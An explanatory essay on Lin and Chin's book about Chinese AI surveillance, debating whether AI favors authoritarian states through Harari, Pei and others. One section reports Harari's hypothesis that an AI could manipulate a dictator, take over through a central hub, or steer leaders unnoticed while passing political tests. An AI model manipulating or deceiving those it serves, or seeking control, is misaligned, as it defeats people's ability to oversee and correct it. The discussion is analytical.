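# Liza Lin's Reporting on Chinese Surveillance and the Debate over AI and Authoritarian Control

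## What did Liza Lin and Josh Chin find about AI and control in China?

Liza Lin is a journalist from Singapore who covers technology for The Wall Street Journal. She and her colleague Josh Chin wrote *Surveillance State* (2022), a reported book about how China's Communist Party uses cameras, personal data and artificial intelligence to govern. A surveillance state is a government that monitors its population continuously and uses the data to steer behavior and prevent opposition. China uses surveillance very differently from one place to another. In Xinjiang, the northwestern homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people, police used the technology to select people for internment. In Hangzhou, a rich city near Shanghai, officials used much the same technology to clear traffic jams and catch litterers.

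Chin and Lin argue that both belong to one attempt to change how a state controls a society, and that the Party took the method from Silicon Valley. Chin explained the comparison in Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance* (2023), a podcast interview with him and Lin. Google, Amazon and Facebook learned to collect huge amounts of data on people's behavior and use it to predict what they would do next, which made advertising more lucrative. The Party collects the same kind of data so that officials can act before a problem occurs, whether it is a protest or a traffic jam.

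The ambition to control society through information is older than China's surveillance technology. Qian Xuesen, the scientist who built China's rocket program, worked in the United States until the 1950s. While confined to his Los Angeles home as the FBI investigated him as a suspected spy, he read Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, a founding text on how information can control complex systems. Back in China, he wanted to apply the idea to society. In a 1989 essay, he divided society into economic, political and ideological subsystems and warned of chaos if they fell out of harmony. Party leaders gradually came to see society as an engineering problem, Chin said in The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*, the transcript of a Sinica podcast interview. Internet-protocol cameras later supplied part of the technology Qian had lacked, letting police link whole networks of cameras and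 run recognition software on the footage.

### The reporters and their sources

Lin came to the subject in 2017, when she was covering startups and noticed how much investment was going into Chinese facial recognition. In Barboza's *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its 'All-Seeing' Surveillance State* (2022), she described a visit to one of the companies, SenseTime. A screen covering an entire wall of the office showed the street outside, and the software drew a box around every pedestrian and vehicle and labeled each one, for example as a red shirt or a green Toyota. SenseTime's staff told the reporters that police departments were buying the product.

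The first story ran that June. Goldkorn (2017), in *China's 170 million surveillance cameras know your face*, summarized its main numbers, which were 170 million cameras in the country and a forecast of 450 million more by 2020. In 2022 Lin put the total at more than 400 million, so the forecast was probably too high. The series later included an investigation in Xinjiang, which New America, the think tank where Chin later held a fellowship, lists as "Twelve Days in Xinjiang". The series won the 2018 Gerald Loeb Award for international reporting, and the citation from UCLA Anderson, the business school that gives the prize, names a team of thirteen people.

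Lin's later reporting has moved toward trade and chips. She was on a Journal team that was a Pulitzer finalist in 2021 for its coverage of Xi Jinping, and her National Press Foundation biography lists a 2024 Hinrich Foundation award for reporting on trade. Roush (2025), in *WSJ's Lin named Knight Science Journalism Fellow at MIT*, described her beat as the technology rivalry between the United States and China, supply chains and semiconductors. The fellowship covered the 2025-26 academic year, and the Knight Science Journalism Program (2026) has since announced the next class. Most recently, an MIT interview by Beketova (2026) described her as a Singapore-based technology reporter for the Journal.

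Lin and Chin divided the work on the book. Chin told The China Project that he covered Xinjiang, elite politics, New York, Shenzhen, and a Chinese surveillance sale to Uganda. Lin covered Hangzhou and the Chinese and American technology companies. They shared the chapters on privacy and on the feeling of being watched. Lin described her half as the "more attractive and alluring aspects" of the system. She had not set out to find these, since both reporters began by assuming that state surveillance was simply sinister.

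Lin and Chin's access shrank as they worked. In 2017 the startups happily showed off their police contracts, which made the reporting easy, but they were also raising money and had every reason to impress. They became guarded after the first stories. In early 2020 China expelled Chin and two Journal colleagues, and he and Lin finished the book from abroad. Lin relied increasingly on documents. A source had told her that much of the surveillance equipment came from Silicon Valley, and she tested the tip by reading hundreds of Chinese government contracts, which specified brands and models even for hard drives. She told Beketova that the government has since removed such contracts from public view. Researchers still find some, however. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report on a new study of Xinjiang, Tibet and other regions that draws on more than 300,000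 procurement records.

### Xinjiang

The book's introduction, *Dystopia on the Doorstep* (Macmillan), opens with Tahir Hamut, a Uyghur poet and filmmaker in Urumqi, the regional capital. In May 2017, police called him and his wife, Marhaba, to a station and kept them in a windowless basement for an afternoon. Officers took their blood and fingerprints and recorded their voices as they read aloud from a Uyghur newspaper. Finally, the officers scanned their faces. Tahir sat before a camera with three lenses and turned his head from side to side while a woman at a computer told him he was going too fast, then too slow. He got it right on his third try, and Marhaba on her sixth. A program used his scan to build a mathematical model of his face so that street cameras could recognize him from any angle.

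Police used other details besides these identifying biometrics to judge what sort of person someone was, and in the early days they gathered many of them on paper. Every Uyghur had to fill in a form about how often and where they prayed and whom they knew abroad. Chin told Gaslit Nation that the authorities tracked people's journeys, how much gasoline they bought, their visits to Muslim-majority countries, their mosque attendance, and whether they had a Koran stored on their phone.

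All this data went into a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the police ran with help from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. In their joint written interview, Tiezzi's *Josh Chin and Liza Lin on China's Domestic Surveillance* (2023), Lin and Chin said that the platform's design came from a system for tracking enemy fighters. The authorities in Xinjiang used it to analyze each person's record and rate the threat they might pose in the future.

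The authorities built checkpoints to act on the ratings. Uyghurs had to scan their faces and identity cards at bazaars, banks, hotels and markets, and at new gates across Urumqi. If the system had marked a person as "unsafe", the scan set off an alarm and guards took that person to a police station. Many went from there to internment camps, which police called schools, where the state subjected people to political indoctrination without any legal process. In Tahir's neighborhood, he saw the young men who baked flatbread disappear first, then butchers and drivers, then middle-aged men and some women. He began sleeping with a set of clothes beside the bed because he had heard of police dragging people out in their underwear. He and his family escaped to the United States, and by Chin's account he was the last prominent Uyghur intellectual to get out.

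Parts of this account rest on one family's testimony. Lin said in Chan's *The State of Surveillance in China* (2022) that the reporters went to Xinjiang several times and could confirm such things as the look of Tahir's neighborhood. For many details they had only Tahir and his relatives, so they interviewed them repeatedly and kept what everyone consistently agreed on. Tahir had also carried a copy of the data form out of China, which is stronger evidence than memory that personal details were collected. Chin described his own encounter with the cameras to Coda Story. He and a colleague were lost on a dirt road near the city of Korla when they found police cars in front of and behind them, and an officer told him that a camera had recognized their license plate.

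Tahir's case is weaker evidence about the rating. In the basement he had no idea what the police would do with his data. Uyghurs in Urumqi inferred how the data was used from the alarms, the disappearances and reports of a system that sorted people by how "safe" they were. Lin has said that a million people could be interned "because an algorithm said that they might be a danger". That description gives the algorithm a large role, but officials chose which facts counted as dangerous, including prayer. Whether the software then predicted anything is a separate question. Lin told Chan that the systems tracked, "or at least purported to track", exposure to radical Islam.

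Lin also did not treat Xinjiang as typical of China. She told Barboza that elsewhere the state is all-seeing "in a retrospective sense", meaning that police can easily retrace someone's steps and purchases after that person does something wrong. This is partly because they need only a senior officer's signature to get data from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, whereas American police would need a judge's approval. Instant alerts and predictive policing were common in Xinjiang, but she did not think the state had rolled them out uniformly. Outside the region, the state closely watched only a few groups, including former convicts, dissidents and the mentally ill, until Covid brought tracking to nearly everyone.

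### Hangzhou

The roads in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, had not kept up with the city's growth. Lin told The China Project that Hangzhou's traffic system combines feeds from cameras at intersections with the GPS positions of cars, then adjusts the lights to keep heavy traffic moving. It automatically alerts traffic police when the cameras detect an accident, and ambulance crews can flip a switch that turns the lights green along their route. Lin interviewed a man whose mother had fallen into a river, and Lin said the switch halved the time it took to get the woman to medical care. Police in the city use the same kind of system to look for criminal suspects.

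Chin and Lin's clearest numbers are about City Eye, a network of AI-equipped cameras that spots litter, unlicensed vendors and similar offenses. It is run by the *chengguan*, the officers who enforce order on city streets. Chin and Lin got into its command center, and in a joint interview with China Leadership Monitor (2022) they said the local commander had told them that his patrols found 2,600 potential violations in one six-month period, while the cameras, which ran around the clock, flagged 19,000.

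That is about seven times as many, and it shows how much more a city can notice when software monitors its streets. The figures don't show how often the software was right. Both come from the man in charge of the system, and they count potential violations, before anyone has established that an offense took place. Detecting litter is also very different from detecting political views, because a camera can't see what somebody thinks of the Party.

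Officials have an incomplete picture even in Hangzhou, one of the places where they had come closest to a single one. Chin and Lin told Tiezzi that Chinese agencies guard their data from one another, that companies guard theirs even more closely, and that computer systems often cannot exchange records even when the central government insists on sharing. Engineers call these separate stores of data "data islands", and the two described China as a huge archipelago of them.

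### Winning consent and watching oneself

Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that people are wrong to think Chinese digital surveillance is only about oppression. They said the Party also wants people to be content with its rule, and uses surveillance to improve services in cities like Hangzhou. Lin described this to Coda Story as a change in the social contract. For two decades, the Party had offered rising incomes in return for staying in power. That bargain weakened as growth slowed, and outside Xinjiang the Party began to offer an efficient life in exchange for loyalty.

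Some of the surveillance works, and Lin met Chinese people who thought it did them good. She doesn't attribute this to cultural indifference to privacy. She told The China Project that nobody likes being watched, but that awareness of privacy is newer in China and strongest in the biggest cities, and that people worried about their next paycheck have little time for it. The state also influences what people get angry about. State television reports on companies that leak data, but state media kept quiet when a Shanghai police database with the records of about a billion people turned up for sale. Similarly, China's 2021 privacy law sets strict rules for companies but exempts state security. Public approval is hard to interpret under these conditions. Lin found that people outside Xinjiang were "pretty much oblivious" to what was happening there.

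Lin and Chin consider the surveillance state at least as much a work of propaganda as a feat of technology, and they see overlooking the propaganda as the other mistake. State media exaggerate some of the system's powers and invent others. This need not matter to the Party as long as people police themselves, changing their behavior because they believe they are being watched, whether or not they are.

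Lin had a good example of the invention. State media had reported that a facial recognition system in a Hangzhou housing compound was helping to find missing children and elderly people with dementia. She spent a day there asking residents whether they knew a family it had helped. In the management office a promotional video was playing on a loop, showing the system bringing a lost child home. The woman at the counter told her, "Oh, that was me. And we were acting." Lin said that she and Chin had been "completely duped" at first by stories of this kind. (Her discovery is also a reason to treat Hangzhou's official success figures, City Eye's included, with some reserve.)

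The evidence that people then police themselves is thinner than the evidence for the theater. Much of it is testimony, some of it from the reporters. When Chin landed in Tokyo after his expulsion, he felt relief and noticed for the first time how heavily the thought of being overheard had weighed on him. But as a foreign correspondent, he had more reason than most to expect that someone was listening. The ordinary residents Lin describes to Gaslit Nation sounded resigned. Before Covid, most reasoned that if they did nothing wrong they had nothing to fear. That shows they believed in the cameras, but it is much harder to find out what they would have done without them.

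Some of the surveillance works. A review of the book carried by Michigan Public (2022) retells the story of a well-known dissident who bought a slingshot online out of boredom. Police came to his door because they suspected he meant to shoot out the cameras trained on his home. They were wrong about his motive, but he learned that they were monitoring his orders.

Censorship of private messages works differently, because it depends on people not noticing it rather than on their feeling watched. Lin explained that Tencent, the company behind the chat app WeChat, uses software to scan users' messages. If a message contains certain sensitive terms close together, it appears as sent on the sender's phone but never arrives. Someone once tried to send Lin a Journal article about Xi Jinping's growing power, and she never received it.

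### The people behind the cameras

AI did save the Chinese police work in searching and monitoring surveillance feeds. Under the older systems in Xinjiang, officers could spend weeks going through video and audio to retrace one person's movements, but the new software could search hundreds of feeds and find a target in minutes. In Hangzhou, the City Eye commander said he no longer needed the staff who watched the screens, but he kept them on because he would have felt bad about firing them.

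Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that the work had moved to collecting, labeling and entering the enormous amounts of data this kind of software needs. In Xinjiang the government hired large numbers of low-level security workers and sent thousands of civil servants into the countryside to gather information on Uyghurs for the central platform. The checkpoints also needed guards to detain people when a scanner raised an alarm. Tahir's afternoon in the basement took a roomful of officers, and his prayer habits went onto a paper form. A government that wanted to copy Xinjiang would therefore need a very large and fairly competent bureaucracy as well as the cameras, which Chin and Lin gave as one reason no other country had come close.

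The people who staff the system are also the most common reason it fails. Chin and Lin mention guards who fell asleep at checkpoints and police employees who sold surveillance data on the black market.

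## Does their evidence support the claim that AI favors authoritarian states?

The best-known version of the claim is in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an Atlantic essay by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018). He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. Democracy worked better in the twentieth century because nobody at the center of a dictatorship could take in everything fast enough to decide well. Harari thinks this is one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States and fell behind it economically.

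He argues that AI may turn the dictator's old handicap, the wish to have all information and power in one place, into an advantage. Machines can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning works better with more data. A state that ignores privacy and pools its records on a billion people will therefore get better algorithms than a state with partial records on a million. For example, a government that made all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and share their health records would gain a huge lead in genetics over societies that keep such records private.

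Harari returned to the argument in his book *Nexus* (2024) and was less sure of it. He called it "one prominent hypothesis" in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine about the book, and said that nobody knows yet. He also added to the argument, and his clearest example is in *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia. At its height the Securitate, Romania's Communist secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers but still couldn't follow everyone all the time. Phones, cameras and drones could now do the watching, and AI could do the analysis. Harari sees an early case in Iran, where cameras pick out women who drive without a hijab and the state punishes them, for example by confiscating the car.

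This addition concerns how many people a government can watch, whereas the 2018 essay was mostly about how well a government makes decisions. Lin and Chin's evidence is much more relevant to surveillance than to decision-making. The fast video searches they described are the kind of gain Harari has in mind, though the system in Xinjiang still needed a great many people. Newer AI could probably do much of the labeling and data entry, but people would still have to detain those the system flags.

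They offer much less evidence about the quality of decisions. Hangzhou's traffic-light system is a small success for the central processing of information, but running an economy is far harder, and Soviet planners failed at it.

### Did Harari draw on Lin and Chin?

Harari published his essay in 2018, four years before *Surveillance State* came out, so he could have drawn only on the reporters' newspaper stories. He doesn't mention those stories in his section on digital dictatorship. His example there of surveillance already in use is the West Bank, where Israeli algorithms analyze Palestinians' calls, posts and journeys.

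*Nexus* cites Lin only for a newspaper article. Laguna's *Napomene*, the notes to the Serbian edition, list "A World With a Billion Cameras Watching You Is Just Around the Corner", which she wrote with Newley Purnell for the Journal in December 2019. It appears beside two web surveys of cameras and facial recognition, so Harari probably used it for the number of cameras in the world. On Xinjiang, the same chapter cites Human Rights Watch, the United Nations human rights office and another journalist's book, Geoffrey Cain's *The Perfect Police State* (2021). The chapter on totalitarianism, where one would expect to see a debt to Chin and Lin, cites neither of them, and *Surveillance State* does not appear in the notes to the fifth or any later chapter.

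The two arguments are therefore best treated as parallel. Harari based his mainly on the history of Rome, the Soviet Union and Romania, while Chin and Lin based theirs on their reporting in China. Where the arguments agree, each gives the other some support, but that doesn't make Harari's argument one of Chin and Lin's findings or their reporting the basis for his.

### A reviewer's reading

Others have read the book as evidence that the Party's control has grown. In *The Mandarin in the Machine*, a review for the Journal of Democracy, the journal's co-editor William Dobson (2022) calls the book's subject the "newest and most terrifying turn" in the Party's effort to hold on to power. He writes that the Party used to have to chase dissidents before they inspired thousands or went into hiding, and that it now hopes to identify them in advance.

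Dobson thinks the comforts of Hangzhou come from the same insecurity as the camps in Xinjiang. The Party fears both Uyghur separatists and the rising expectations of China's middle class. He reasons that if officials can work out what people want before they ask for it, people may see less need for a say in how the country is run.

That describes what the Party is trying to do, but Dobson is much more doubtful about whether it will succeed. He tells readers who fear an all-knowing Chinese state to "temper their alarmism", partly because of the data islands that Chin and Lin describe. He also compares the project to the Great Leap Forward and the one-child policy, earlier attempts to engineer society that had disastrous unintended consequences. So the review only weakly supports the claim that AI favors authoritarian states, even though Dobson finds the surveillance frightening.

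His most damaging point is that local officials have good reason to sabotage surveillance that could expose their failings to their superiors. Many of them, he argues, care more about the appearance of stability than about stability itself. If he is right, the people who run the system have an interest in making it less accurate.

### Processing information and getting it

Political scientists have long written about this weakness, which they call the information problem of autocracy. Rulers struggle to learn what people think and what is going wrong when speaking up is dangerous. Harari mostly overlooks this problem in his 2018 argument. He describes a central government with more information than it can handle. AI would certainly help with that, but it would help much less if the reports the government received were false.

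Autocrats have ways to reduce the problem, and AI can make some of them easier to use. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, describe the choice a censor faces. Too little censorship lets opponents organize, while too much leaves the central government dependent on regional bureaucrats or the security services, who can exploit that dependence. In the research the paper summarizes, Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead people to act together. The government could keep learning from complaints while making it harder for anyone to organize a protest around them.

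Thousands of Party and police workers originally did this sorting largely by hand. Karpa and colleagues report that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI, has begun to assist and sometimes replace them, which makes censorship cheaper and harder to notice. Selective censorship therefore eases part of the information problem itself, as well as helping the police.​

Cameras can help too, at least with things that happen in the street. When City Eye flags litter, the city no longer depends on a patrolman to notice and report it. Cameras are less able to show what people think of their rulers. Dobson recalls that after Deng Xiaoping the Party briefly allowed some investigative journalism, mostly about finance, and some grassroots civil society, which gave leaders other information. Those channels have closed under Xi Jinping. Dobson worries that the leadership will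 trust algorithms to replace them, and some critics go further and argue that AI will mislead autocrats.

### Comparing places and governments

The claim that AI favors authoritarian states requires evidence that it helps them more than it helps democracies, or that it keeps their rulers in power longer. Chin and Lin reported on one country, China, and did not set out to measure either effect. The Communist Party had ruled China for more than sixty years before the police there bought modern facial recognition.

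The closest thing to a direct test is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched reports of unrest across China with local police purchases of facial recognition, and found that police bought more after unrest in their area. It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police may buy most where they expect trouble. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest. Weather that favored protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers.

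This is much stronger evidence than the City Eye commander's count of potential violations because it includes a comparison and a politically important outcome. It supports the view that facial recognition helps the Chinese state suppress protest. But it only compares places within China, so it cannot show whether a democracy would gain less from the same tools. People who don't protest may also be as angry as before, and a fall in local protests is far from proof that a regime will last.

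The result about companies is relevant to the other part of Harari's argument, that dictatorships will build better AI because they have more data. Karpa and colleagues think there are two opposing effects. Censorship and control discourage original research, as most earlier studies of authoritarian states had found. But a government can also give surveillance data to domestic companies as a kind of subsidy. The companies can use the data to build better surveillance tools, which then collect more data.

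In the figures they used, from 2015 to 2020, China had already overtaken the United States in the total number of AI papers but was only about level with Germany or Britain in high-quality publications in applied AI. They concluded that the United States might keep its lead if progress depended on new ideas, and that China might take it if progress depended on bigger datasets. That was reasonable in 2021, but chatbots have since become the center of the field, and they are trained mainly on text. Footage from police cameras is of little use for that, so the advantage Harari expected from pooled surveillance data may be narrower than it looked.

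Democracies also buy these tools. Dobson notes that India has used facial recognition to identify demonstrators and that American police have a full range of surveillance technology. Harari's West Bank example is awkward for his thesis because he introduces it as a case of surveillance by democracies. He writes that Israel's technology lets surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. The populations of the West Bank and Xinjiang both have little power to challenge the people watching them. It may be more accurate to say that AI strengthens any government that courts, elections and the press fail to restrain. AI would still help autocracies more on average, because they have fewer restraints, but it would also endanger democracies from within.

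### Can a dictator control the AI?

Harari has changed his mind about an important part of the argument. In 2018 he wrote that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He saw it as a tool that would help the powerful become more powerful. By the time of *Nexus*, he was telling Noema that AI is an agent that can make its own decisions, and that dictators should fear it.

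Harari says that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In his view, an autocrat who gives AI a large role in government brings in a more capable subordinate that the autocrat doesn't know how to control. He told Spotmedia that an AI trying to take over the United States would have to deal with Congress, the courts, state governors, the media and large companies, even if it had learned to manipulate the president. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

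Karpa and colleagues, citing the political scientist Milan Svolik, similarly divide threats to autocrats into revolution from below and coups from within the palace. Street cameras help mainly against revolution. If Harari is right that coups are the greater danger, even very good surveillance of the public leaves a ruler vulnerable to the main threat.

The argument assumes that the ruler has put everything in one place, and Chin and Lin's reporting suggests that China hasn't. The data islands that hinder the Party would also hinder an AI trying to seize control through a single hub. The danger Harari describes would grow as the Party came closer to the unified system it wants.

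Harari's other objection applies even to an obedient AI. A central system will make mistakes, and a dictatorship lacks the free press, courts and elections that might correct them. In an example from his 2018 essay, a Palestinian laborer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!", which Facebook's software translated as "Hurt them". Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they realized the error. In Xinjiang, where internment involved no legal process, such an error was much less likely to come to light.

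China's government is trying to keep AI under political control. In 2024 Lin reported for the Journal on the political tests that chatbots must pass there. The Party evidently sees a chatbot that talks freely to the public as a risk, and it can make companies address that risk. The tests are evidence against the idea that the Party sees AI only as a benefit to authoritarian rule.

Harari, however, worries about a different kind of control. Such a test checks whether a model gives acceptable answers to political questions, not how it would behave if officials relied on it to decide whom to promote, whom to arrest or what to tell the leader. A model could refuse every question about the Party's failings and still give Party leaders bad advice or steer them without their noticing. Lin's reporting shows that the Party can discipline the companies that make chatbots, which is much easier than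 controlling an AI it has given real power.

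## What do the rebuttals say, and how well do they hold?

In *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2023) argues that China's system of control depends mainly on a disciplined party that can get ordinary citizens to watch one another, though he accepts that cameras and databases have strengthened the system. He calls the Party's aim preventive repression, which means identifying and stopping opponents before they act rather than crushing protest afterwards. The Party turned to it after 1989, when it ended the Tiananmen protests by killing a great many people and badly damaged its reputation.

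Pei wasn't replying to Lin and Chin. He said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that he had started work on the subject about eight years earlier, after press reports about high-tech surveillance drew his interest. He knows their book, and told the podcast Democracy Paradox that they had described the newest technology very well, but that journalists don't have as much time as scholars and he had spent six years just collecting data. His own evidence comes from other sources.

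### Informants and blacklists

Most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish yearbooks about their accomplishments, including in law enforcement, and some inadvertently include figures that the state normally keeps secret. Pei combined these figures to estimate that between 0.7 and 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, serve as *xinxiyuan*, the most general kind of informant. Most are unpaid. The Party can recruit them cheaply because it controls business permits, jobs and places in graduate school.

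In an interview with Cheung (2024), *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei said that only about 3 percent of what these informants report concerns dissidents and other "enemies". The rest is about what is going on in society. The network therefore also partly solves the information problem of autocracy, because it warns officials of trouble that nobody would raise in public.

The police run separate informants, and Pei's best source on them is a police gazette from Shaanxi province. About a tenth of these informants infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, two-fifths watched places such as railway stations and shopping malls, and the other half passed on what they heard.

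The gazette's figures cover 15 years and show a clear increase, but they stop in 2003, more than a decade before Chinese police began using facial recognition. Pei told Democracy Paradox that this makes it very hard to say what has happened since, and guessed that the number of informants is probably stable. His evidence shows that the Party relies on an enormous number of people, but not whether technology has reduced the number it needs.

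Pei also knows much more about the people who carry out surveillance than about the technology. He acknowledges that outsiders have little idea how the high-tech system works, because the details are secret and procurement records mostly show what hardware the authorities bought. The government contracts Lin used have the same weakness, as does ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), for which Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analyzed some 76,000 procurement notices issued between 2004 and May 2020. They found officials buying surveillance equipment in the largest cities and the smallest villages, but judged its coordination "partial at best" and its efficacy uncertain. Their evidence covers far more of China than the places Chin and Lin visited and supports the two reporters' account of agencies that don't share data, but it doesn't show that the surveillance fails.

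Pei and the two reporters agree about much of this. Chin and Lin had already said that AI shifted human work more than it eliminated it, and that few governments had the bureaucracy to copy China. Pei says that a foreign autocrat can import the cameras but not the Chinese Communist Party. They differ in emphasis, and Pei's comparison with East Germany suggests that he may slightly understate the importance of the technology. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 190,000 informants, roughly the same share of the population as informants in China today. Yet Pei considers the Chinese system much more powerful, partly because police in Shanghai can locate a visitor from Beijing as soon as the visitor's phone is on.

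Pei's best-known prediction is that the system could be overwhelmed if a bad economy added another 1 percent of the population to the state's blacklists. The police keep one list, mostly of former convicts, and local political authorities keep another, which includes protesters, members of banned religious groups and people who repeatedly petition the government. Pei puts the total at 7.3 to 12.7 million people. In her interview with him, Cheung put his estimate at 0.76 to 0.91 percent of the population. Both ranges are below 1 percent, though they don't quite match, since 7.3 million is only about 0.5 percent.

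The reasoning is that close surveillance takes a lot of work. Before the national legislature meets each March, officials knock on doors to check that people on the lists are at home, and sometimes assign a team of five to a single target. Local governments pay about 85 percent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money. The argument is plausible, but the doubling is an illustration, and Pei has not measured the point at which the system would be overwhelmed. Officials could visit fewer people or use software to choose whom to visit. Pei expects the Party to fall back on harsher repression if surveillance stops working, so the government could survive even if the system were overwhelmed.

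### Rulers who hear what they expect

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) raise a different objection, that AI may leave a dictator worse informed. They argue against Harari by name. Their essay appeared in the September/October 2022 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, just as *Surveillance State* came out, so it is a parallel argument rather than a reply to the book.

They start from Norbert Wiener, whose *Cybernetics* inspired Qian Xuesen, and treat governments as systems that need feedback to correct themselves. Autocrats get little feedback, so machine learning looks to them like a way to learn what people think without the risk of asking.

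But a ruler's beliefs influence what the software looks for, what data it learns from and how officials read the results. Suppose police use past arrest records to train a program to find dissidents. It will point them toward groups they already distrust, they will make more arrests there, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. This can happen in a democracy too, but there the people it harms have some chance of exposing the mistake. In an autocracy, the software may reproduce officials' prejudices without anyone being free to say so.

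The mechanism is sound, but the essay's Chinese cases are mostly about ordinary bureaucratic dishonesty. In Wuhan, local officials bypassed an online disease-reporting system and punished the doctor who raised the alarm about Covid. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, whose success Xi had credited partly to big data and AI, officials moved poor people into city apartments to improve the statistics. Both cases show how bad data reaches the top, but not how an algorithm makes a ruler's mistake worse. The argument is also about the quality of decisions, and a government that badly misjudges its people can still be very effective at arresting them.

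In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) apply a similar argument to repression itself. They discuss much of the same Chinese evidence as Chin and Lin, but their notes cite Pei, not *Surveillance State*. They point out that dissidents are rare, so even accurate software will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat and the software is right 99 percent of the time. In a city of a million, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be a threat. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real opponents.

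Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the same city would have about 100 false alarms, and half the people flagged would be real threats. Better AI would make a big difference if police could make it that accurate. But honest data to train it on is hard to get, because people hide their views and officials adjust their reports.

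The argument also assumes that a government minds punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, the authorities tolerated this on a vast scale. Pei told Democracy Paradox that the repression there defeated the purpose of surveillance, which is to make brutality unnecessary. He may be right, but the Party kept control of the region.

### Zero-Covid as a test

From 2020 until December 2022, China tried to stamp out every outbreak of Covid with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Health codes on people's phones, typically green, yellow or red, determined whether they could travel or enter a building. If surveillance and central control give a government an advantage, that advantage should have been visible in China's response to Covid.

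China did contain Covid at first. Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that by November 2020 China had reported fewer than 87,000 cases and just over 4,600 deaths, while the United States had nearly 12 million cases and 250,000 deaths. The Chinese figures are official, but Thornton (2023) also writes in *The A4 Movement* that most of the country stayed largely free of Covid for the better part of two years.

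Pei's explanation of this success fits his general view. He told Parete (2024), in *China's Sentinel State*, that phone tracking, built with Alibaba and Tencent, was vital, as was "grid management", in which one person watches over and provides services to about 300 families. Facial recognition wasn't much use when everyone was indoors. He also thinks about half the population complied because they didn't want to get sick. If so, the early lockdowns were a fairly easy test of the state's power.

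The Omicron variant then spread too fast for the system to track. Shanghai tried milder, neighborhood-level restrictions in March 2022, but they failed to stop the virus, and the city went through a long lockdown with food shortages. By May, the Party had disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over outbreaks, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Thornton. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) describes how few officials then dared to prepare for the policy's end, because even stocking up on fever medicine could look like doubt about Xi's policy. Reported infections fell during the two weeks around the Party congress in October, and Pei could not tell whether officials had tightened restrictions or health authorities had hidden cases.

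Fear and politics are enough to explain this, though it looks a lot like the delusion that Farrell and colleagues warned about. Xi had staked his authority on the policy and told the Party to fight anyone who questioned it. Some warnings got through anyway. The founder of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones in China, reportedly told the leadership in a letter that the country could lose its place as the world's factory. By then, Xi's unwillingness to change course was at least as much of a problem as his lack of information.

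The health codes offer one good example of officials corrupting a digital system. When a banking scandal in Henan province left depositors unable to withdraw their money in 2022, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red so that they couldn't travel to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the case to show how such a system loses public trust. The system must also have become less useful to Beijing, since a red code no longer reliably meant a risk of infection.

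On November 24, a fire killed at least ten people in a locked-down apartment building in Urumqi. Protests followed in at least 39 cities, and many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. Some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. Pei told Cheung that the protests caught Beijing by surprise, partly because they spread on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty and the police in Shanghai had to wait for instructions. More fundamentally, he says, the system monitors known threats and cannot predict unknown ones. A student with no record of dissent would probably not have been on either blacklist.

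Chin and Lin's interview with China Leadership Monitor was published on December 2, but they had apparently given their answers before the zero-Covid protests. They mention growing public anger and a lone protester's banner in Beijing that October, but not the protests. They said that because of the surveillance state, "It no longer matters if people disagree with Xi," and that he had the technological and political tools to enforce his will. The government dismantled most of zero-Covid five days after the interview was published.

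Their statement was too strong, though the protests may not have been the main reason the government ended zero-Covid. Pei gives more weight to Omicron and the economic cost, and notes that the government had begun to relax the rules slightly on November 10. From changes in official language, he infers that Xi decided to end the policy at an emergency meeting on November 27, and that the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Party newspaper, calls the protests a major political factor in the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*. In both accounts, Xi could not ignore public opinion. Both also imply that his delay did the public great harm, since some academic models estimate that 1 to 1.5 million people died in the two months after reopening.

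### Tracing the protesters

Chin and Lin were closer to the truth about what would happen to the protesters. Thornton reports that police used phone location data to identify people who had been there, then called them in for questioning days later. They found others through facial recognition cameras, informants and the contacts of people they had already arrested. In Shanghai, officers stopped people on the street and in the subway to search their phones for foreign messaging apps.

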